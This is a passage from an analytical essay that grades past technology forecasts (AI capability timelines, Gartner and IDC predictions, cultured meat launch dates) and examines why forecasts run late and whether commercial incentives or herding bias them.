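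But the scenario also had AI making AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR studied Anthropic's research that autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding as a speed-up of about two, "several months ahead" of the scenario. The two numbers measure slightly different things. In his summary, METR estimated that capabilities were improving at twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of it, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6 times what it was, which is close to the scenario's figure but below it.

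Outsiders can't check this estimate thoroughly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' best guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The authors' dates got later during 2025 and then earlier again, when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These revisions look more like responses to evidence than the Horizon Report's repeated forecasts that a technology was two to three years away.

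Other AI forecasters also publish their misses. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Gartner and Nucleus Research reported much higher rates for themselves, but the State of AI Report's record is more useful because it lists every prediction with its verdict and the reason for it.

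*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment, rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it counts one as a clear miss: the prediction that openly available models would fade.

### Lawsuits and agents

In October 2025, Gartner predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because companies had too few safeguards. The deadline is less than four weeks away. Gartner's announcement doesn't define such a claim, and courts don't count claims under that name.

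If Gartner meant only lawsuits that blame an AI system for someone's death, reaching 2,000 from a small base would have taken about 140 new cases a month. That many cases would be hard to overlook, so the forecast has probably failed. If it also meant every negligence claim over a death in which a hospital or carmaker had used some AI, the number could be much larger, but nobody could count the claims without reading the case files. The prediction came with advice to set aside money for damaging incidents, but to decide how much, a company would have needed the number of claims against firms like itself.

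Forecasts about AI agents in companies have similar problems. In late 2024 Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027. One small trial is enough to count, so the 2025 prediction may well have come true without agents doing much of any company's work. In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%. This forecast measures what vendors put in their products, and a company could have these applications without using the agents.

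The best evidence of business use is what customers pay. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. By August 2026, according to the *AI 2027* team, the company's total annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year for several years. This revenue is strong evidence that some organisations use AI heavily and that forecasters who doubted demand were wrong. It can't confirm Deloitte's or Gartner's percentages, because a few large customers can produce the same revenue as thousands of small ones. Checking those percentages, like checking Forrester's prediction about companies that build their own agents, requires a count of firms.

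Gartner also predicted that by 2028, AI agents would handle 90% of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion. If $15 trillion is 90% of the total, the total is only about $17 trillion a year. But purchases between businesses are about as large as world output, which is over $100 trillion, so Gartner must have had a narrower market in mind or the two figures measure different things. Anyone grading the prediction in 2028 will also have to decide whether an agent has handled a purchase if it only compares suppliers and a person places the order.

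### Timelines that are still open

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when AI will match humans at most work. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to be interesting but distant enough that the forecaster risks little embarrassment. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's.

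The newest large survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), falls within the same window. It asked when most members of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

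The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These dates are 24 and 21 years after the survey, which is a reason to ask what evidence supports them, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065, but only on the condition that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% closer to 2057 than to 2050.

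The panel's shorter forecasts already look too slow. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts' median year for reaching 8 hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so their answers imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have passed 8 hours by about October 2026, at least on tasks similar to the old ones.

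This doesn't show that the panel's date for artificial general intelligence is also too late, because software tasks with checkable answers are a small part of the work its definition covers. Accuracy on short-term questions has also been a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

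The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

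## What the cases share: late arrival, commercial incentives and imitation

People who distrust technology forecasts usually suspect that forecasters predict changes too early, slant their forecasts for commercial gain, or copy one another. There is fairly good evidence that predictions are too early, at least for adoption. Research firms clearly have commercial incentives, but it is much harder to show that these affect their forecasts, and harder still to show that forecasters copy one another.

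### Are the dates too early?

A grader could test for timing optimism by counting how many events in a complete set of dated forecasts came late and how many came early. Events that still haven't happened must count as late.

The table gives slippage for 17 dated forecasts. "Over" marks an event that hadn't happened at the last check, so the true figure is higher. The forecast about distance learning comes from *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010). Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst ask a conference audience, about ten years after the forecast, whether it had come true, and very few people raised their hands.

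| Kind | Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Most leading CASE tools support object orientation (Gartner) | 1991 | 1994 | 1998 | 2.3 |
| Capability | Livestock cloned from body cells (Japanese survey) | about 1996 | 2015 | by February 1997 | near 0 |
| Capability | Supercomputer reaches 20 quadrillion operations per second (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2009 | 2012, on IBM's schedule | 1.3 |
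| Capability | AI scores 60% on OSWorld (AI Digest readers) | start of 2025 | end of 2025 | before the deadline | under 1 |
| Capability | AI scores 88% on SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest readers) | start of 2025 | end of 2025 | after the deadline, if at all | over 1 |
| Capability | Events of *AI 2027* up to mid-2026 | 2025 | 2025–26 | somewhat late | 1.1–1.4 |
| Adoption | Large enterprises run ATM to the desktop (Gartner) | 1992 | 1997 | not by 1998 | over 1.2 |
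| Adoption | Distance learning is mainstream on 80% of campuses (Gartner) | 1996 | 2001 | not by about 2006 | over 2 |
| Adoption | Online services are the main source of legal help (Susskind) | 1996 | 2015 | not by 2026, in money | over 1.6 |
| Adoption | 50 billion connected devices (Evans) | 2011 | 2020 | not by 2022 | over 1.2 |
| Adoption | Windows Phone passes iOS (IDC) | 2011 | 2015 | not by 2016 | over 1.2 |
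| Adoption | 926 million smartphones sold in a year (implied by IDC) | 2011 | 2015 | about 2014, at steady growth | 0.75 |
| Adoption | Internet traffic of 966 exabytes a year (Cisco) | 2011 | 2015 | about 2016 | 1.1 |
| Adoption | Games are mainstream in teaching (Horizon Report) | 2012 | 2015 | apparently not by 2019 | over 2.3 |
| Adoption | Bots handle a quarter of internal legal requests (Gartner) | 2020 | 2023 | almost certainly not by 2024 | over 1.3 |
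| Adoption | Technology takes 12% of in-house legal budgets (Gartner) | 2021 | 2025 | not by 2026 | over 1.2 |
| Adoption | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $16 billion a year (AI Digest readers) | start of 2025 | end of 2025 | before the deadline | under 1 |

Thirteen of the 17 forecasts were late and four came true early. The early ones were two of the six capability forecasts and two of the 11 adoption forecasts, so capability forecasts did somewhat better, though the sample is small. The two early adoption forecasts were about smartphones and AI services, which customers could start using straight away. Many of the late ones depended on colleges, companies or legal departments changing how they worked.

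These 17 forecasts aren't a random sample. Several are well known only because they failed, and three came from one survey. Fye and colleagues scored a much larger set and found that early and late errors were about equally common, though such a comparison can easily leave out predicted events that never happened.

### Cultured meat

Predictions about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, provide a larger and more uniform sample. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) covers 273 public predictions, most of them made by the companies. By January 2022, 90 predictions about products reaching the market had come due. Ten were right (11%), and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale.

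Even the correct predictions are not very impressive. Three of the first nine were only that a product was "at least" some number of years away. A fourth was Eat Just's announcement in December 2020 that it would start selling its chicken nuggets that week.

The nuggets, about 70% cultured, went on sale at a private members' club in Singapore on 19 December 2020. Measured against that date, the slippage of some of the failed predictions was:

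- **Paul Kosnik, a scientist, June 2006:** within five years, if funding was available: 14.5 / 5 = 2.9
- **Jason Matheny of the research charity New Harvest, August 2009:** within ten years: 11.3 / 10 ≈ 1.1
- **Just, as Eat Just was then called, February 2018:** by the end of the year: 34 months / 10 months = 3.4
- **Just again, February 2019:** by the end of the year: 22 months / 10 months = 2.2

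Matheny's prediction would pass under the 30% rule, so a more lenient grader would find more than ten hits. The pandemic probably delayed some products due in 2020 or 2021, but Just had missed both of its deadlines before the pandemic began.

The 80 misses are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all of them depended on the same technology. If that technology is late, all those predictions fail together. Counting only predictions that have come due also makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, since a forecast for 2035 can't be graded yet. But only 18 of the 113 market predictions still open looked more than five years ahead.

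The sale in Singapore also fulfilled only the easiest kind of prediction. Eat Just sold the nuggets at a loss, and the club later offered only about ten takeaway portions a week. The target dates had passed for three of the 28 predictions that cultured meat would match the price of ordinary meat, and all three were wrong.

### Why forecasts run late

One likely cause is that forecasters focus on the invention and think too little about what has to happen afterwards. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied Delphi surveys from Germany and Austria and found that the more people said they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were. He blames their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to make a product and get people to use it. The bias was stronger for new ways of organising work.

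These neglected problems turn up throughout the record. Environmental constraints and long-lived infrastructure held back transport technology, legal AI tools cost more than paralegals, and hospital doctors didn't want a computer to change how they worked. A forecaster can judge each obstacle sensibly and still name too early a date. Suppose a product needs a working design, an affordable price, a regulator's approval and customers willing to change their habits, and that each has an independent 80% chance of being in place by 2030. The chance that all four are in place is

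0.8⁴ ≈ 41%,

so the product will probably be late even though nothing in particular was likely to go wrong.

This isn't the whole explanation for cultured meat. A former cultured-meat scientist who commented on Dullaghan's results thought the core technical problems were far harder than most people knew, or "would care to admit".

Another proposed cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Just's forecasts fit this well, since the company was twice wrong about its own launch less than a year ahead. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009) describes a more expensive case, the German motorway toll system built by Toll Collect. The delay left so little money for roads that it threatened 70,000 construction jobs. As the article's title suggests, a late project may reflect honest misjudgement or a promise that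 its backers knew was doubtful, and the missed date alone isn't enough to tell which.

Research firms mostly forecast other people's projects, so the planning fallacy should affect them less directly. But an analyst who relies on vendors' schedules will inherit the vendors' optimism. That may have happened with CASE tools, where Gartner admitted it had overestimated how fast the vendors would move.

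Forecasters may also believe what they want to be true. Hinesight, Andy Hines's blog, describes research on "desirability bias", which leads experts to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Many people who work on cultured meat want to end factory farming. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, which most of them presumably wanted to succeed.

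Selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody's judgement were biased. The researcher Anders Sandberg suggested in response to Dullaghan that pessimists don't make predictions, because they think the technology is impossible, irrelevant or too uncertain to put a date on. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* similarly argued that optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and that this makes experts' dates for human-level AI decades too early. That now looks doubtful as a general rule, because AI experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on the benchmarks, though by less than the superforecasters did. Some of the experts' optimism probably came from knowledge of the field.

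### Who pays the research firms

Gartner sells advice both to organisations that buy technology and to companies that sell it. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $6.5 billion. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights business, which sells research and access to analysts, mostly by subscription, and the rest came mainly from conferences and consulting. In a shareholder letter for 2024, Gartner said technology vendors accounted for "a little under one quarter" of its contract value, the yearly worth of its subscriptions. That is a bit less than $1.3 billion.

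Other clients therefore pay about three times as much as vendors, and many of them lose money if a forecast persuades them to buy too early, which should give Gartner some reason to be cautious. But both groups need more advice when they expect great changes. Gartner tells shareholders in its annual report that AI "creates a long-term growth runway" because executives will be dealing with its effects for years. A firm in this position has more reason to predict that something important is about to happen than to favour any one product.

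Most complaints about bias concern the Magic Quadrant, Gartner's chart comparing the vendors in a market. Gartner denies that vendors can pay for a better position. *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?* (DiPerna, 2019), written by a specialist in Gartner's ombudsman's office, answers "nothing" and points out that vendors don't have to be clients to brief analysts. Gartner held more than 12,000 vendor briefings in 2018.

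But vendors who pay do get more access to analysts. David Rossiter, who co-founded an institute for people who manage companies' relations with analysts, said in Strategic Sourceror (2018) that a vendor who doesn't pay might brief an analyst four times a year and get no advice back, while a client can talk to its chosen analysts every week or so. In *Do you need to pay Gartner to be in the Magic Quadrant* (2016), he writes that the vast majority of analysts are independent and objective. But even an honest analyst who hears about one company's plans every week may come to overestimate their importance.

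Gartner forbids analysts to discuss research in progress during these paid conversations. Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs* says vendors sometimes get between four hours and a week to check a document for factual errors before publication. These rules are a sensible guard against favouring one vendor over another, but they offer less protection against a bias that suits all vendors, such as expecting a technology to spread sooner than it will.

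Some firms also write white papers that vendors pay for and approve. Hartstein notes that these appear under the analyst firm's name and that vendors use them as marketing. A buyer should treat any forecast in these papers as the vendor's own.

### What the buyers think, and what the firms reply

The chief information officers Tech Monitor interviewed were unenthusiastic about analysts' predictions. Greg Morley of United Living said that the predictions tend to be "aspirational" and suit organisations with large budgets. He hadn't bought a report in five years, but would happily subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong. Another officer, a Gartner subscriber for several years, found predictions useful as background but never specific enough to plan with.

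Shaun Le Geyt of Parkinson's UK was the most suspicious. At a previous employer, a vendor had called him to sell a cloud service and mentioned a submission to Gartner. Le Geyt understood that his answers would be passed on and might shape an analyst's report. He called Gartner a "massive selling machine". The three interviews show that some customers distrust the forecasts, but not that their distrust is justified.

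Gartner replied that its work goes through "rigorous" peer review and that ethical principles govern its analysts. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that a document took him 42 days to publish and went through two reviews by colleagues and a third by the leader of his field. If it was controversial, as many as 17 people might "kick it to bits". Renee Murphy of Forrester told Tech Monitor that her firm reviews its predictions every year, and that an officer who relied on them alone wouldn't keep the job for long. She added that officers' peers may be no better at forecasting.

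Peer review of this kind can catch weak reasoning, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that everyone in the firm shares. It may also not apply equally to all of the firm's work. Pollock and Williams, who study technology markets at Edinburgh, observed Gartner's work and its customers for several years. They found that Gartner defended its market categories and vendor rankings carefully, because money depended on them. Its broad predictions looked more like provocations, which it "launched into the ether" and didn't defend for long.

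When the analyst reviewed his old forecasts at a conference, the audience of over 200 laughed with him at the failures. Pollock and Williams concluded that such failures seemed to do little harm to the firm's reputation. One talk is weak evidence for that, but if they are right, Gartner has little commercial reason to make its dates more accurate.

### Do incentives change the forecasts?

The clearest test would compare predictions that vendors and independent forecasters made about the same event at the same time, and check whose were more accurate. Tichy's study comes close. Among self-rated top experts, he found that those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. But he measured how optimistic the answers were, not whether they came true, and people in business might have known something the others didn't.

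Cultured meat may eventually allow a proper comparison of independent and company forecasts. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* compared an independent panel's forecast with the companies' poor record. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, two outside evaluators thought the panel was too pessimistic, partly because it was small and a unit error had lowered its estimates. One of them, Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, called the method sound but the framing too pessimistic. Independence from vendors evidently doesn't determine whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

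The other cases are mixed. Cisco made one accurate and one inaccurate forecast of connected devices in 2011, and it had the same commercial interest in both. Gartner was too pessimistic about PC sales in 2009, although its clients included PC makers. The Horizon Report, which had no products to sell, predicted three years in a row that games were two to three years away.

Economists have better data on stock analysts, who forecast company profits for banks and brokers. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that optimists did better than equally accurate pessimists. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when an analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares, and so earned fees from selling them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that analysts' first forecasts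 of the year were more optimistic for banks that might hire them. They didn't find this for banks that were unlikely to.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied analysts who started the year optimistic and turned pessimistic just before results came out. Managers like this pattern because the company can then beat the forecast. These analysts were less likely to lose their jobs, and their forecasts were more accurate, presumably because managers told them more. So a forecaster can gain useful information by pleasing a source, which makes the bias harder to condemn or detect.

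The analogy with technology analysts is limited. Technology research firms don't earn underwriting fees, and most of their money comes from clients who aren't vendors. Companies also publish their profits every quarter, so anyone can check a stock analyst's forecast within months. If stock analysts are rewarded for optimism even under those conditions, optimism could survive more easily in technology forecasting, where outcomes take years and often nobody counts them. But this is an inference that the studies of stock analysts can't confirm.

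### Why similar lists don't prove copying

Several firms may put the same technology at the top of their lists without copying each other, because they have read the same news, heard the same vendors and answered the same clients. Gartner's annual report describes a system that analyses clients' searches and questions so that analysts can write about whatever is most in demand. If rival firms have similar clients and do something similar, their lists will converge even if no one looks at a competitor's. Repetition by a single firm, such as Gartner listing blockchain four years in a row, also doesn't count as herding.

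Copying can also be reasonable. Suppose each of several firms has its own evidence on whether a technology will arrive by 2030, and each firm's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The first two firms, relying on their own evidence, publish "yes". A third firm's evidence points to "no". If the odds were even to begin with, its odds for "yes" are now

(0.7 / 0.3)² × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

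The third firm should publish "yes" as well. A fourth firm learns nothing new from that and faces the same choice, so ten lists could agree on the evidence of only two firms.

Forecasters also have a less respectable reason to agree, which is to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who invest one after another. Some are smart and receive useful information, others receive only noise, and nobody knows which are which. Smart managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who agrees with a colleague looks smart. The second manager therefore copies the first, even when his own information points the other way. If the investment fails, the two share the blame, whereas a manager who fails alone looks uninformed.

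Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed that, except in special cases, herding occurs in this model even without the assumption that smart managers' information is alike. That makes the theory more general, but it isn't evidence about technology analysts. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews several rival explanations for similar behaviour, including social learning and direct gains from copying others.

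Some evidence from stock analysts supports the reputational theory. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1998) found that older analysts published earlier than younger ones and strayed further from the consensus. This fits the theory if younger analysts have more to lose from an unusual mistake. Older analysts may also know more and so have better grounds for disagreeing.

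The technology forecast that looks most like imitation is probably that of 50 billion connected devices. Cisco's paper gave this number a year after Ericsson did, although the paper's stated starting figure and growth rule produce a very different result. It would have been quite a coincidence for Cisco to reach exactly 50 billion independently. But research firms often disagree in public. Deloitte, for example, described its 2015 satellite forecast as the most pessimistic in the world. In Delphi surveys, showing participants the group's answers has had mixed effects. Establishing herding would require firms' private estimates from before and after they saw their rivals' forecasts.

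### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts help bring about what they describe. The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Chip companies believed it and paid for the research that kept it true. Pollock and Williams accept that expectations can have this effect but warn against assuming that any widely believed forecast will come true, because engineers, customers and rivals can all obstruct it.

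The researchers also saw Gartner's advice affect a single purchase. An English council wanted to buy customer-management software from a small company and asked Gartner about it. The analysts had never heard of the company, and one wrote that the company's proposal wasn't necessarily in the council's best interests. A second analyst later met the company and was impressed, but members of the buying team had already turned against it, and the council dropped it. If Gartner had forecast that the company would struggle to find customers, its own advice would have helped make the forecast come true.

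Forecasts can also influence investors. According to Hartstein, a Forrester analyst wrote in 1996 that SAP's main business software would be obsolete by 2000, and SAP's shares fell 9% in two days. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) presents a model in which rational investors who watch one another can invest heavily in a technology that turns out to be unproductive, causing a boom and then a bust. A forecast of fast growth could look right during such a boom and wrong a few years later.

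If most annual predictions were strongly self-fulfilling, more of them should come true on time. IDC's forecast for Windows Phone was widely reported, but Windows Phone still failed. Forecasts probably influence outcomes most where a few companies control the result and treat the forecast as a target, as chip makers did, and have little influence where millions of customers decide for themselves.

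### Horizon, technology and grader

Slippage tends to be highest for short forecasts because it is the ratio of actual to predicted time. Matheny's ten-year forecast was 16 months late and Just's ten-month forecast was two years late, a similar delay, but their slippages were 1.1 and 3.4. A delay of that size hardly matters in a ten-year plan but makes a prediction for next year wrong. Fye and colleagues still found lower hit rates for long forecasts, because there is more time for an event to be overtaken or abandoned.

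Accuracy varies more clearly with the type of technology. Forecasts about computing have generally been better than those about transport or weapons, and recent forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. In education, law and medicine, developments that require institutions to change their habits have arrived later than forecast, whether the forecaster was a research firm, a professor or a panel of specialists. Since such different forecasters made the same mistake, neglect of practical obstacles explains it better than commercial interest does.

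How optimistic a record looks about timing also depends on who grades it. Of the 13 late forecasts in the table, only Kurzweil's supercomputer and Cisco's internet traffic clearly meet the 30% rule. A grader who asks only whether the event eventually happened would pass several more, and one who accepts a related event would pass most of them. When the audience rejected Gartner's forecast about distance learning, the analyst asked instead how many campuses had a large share of courses taught partly online, and a few more people raised their hands.
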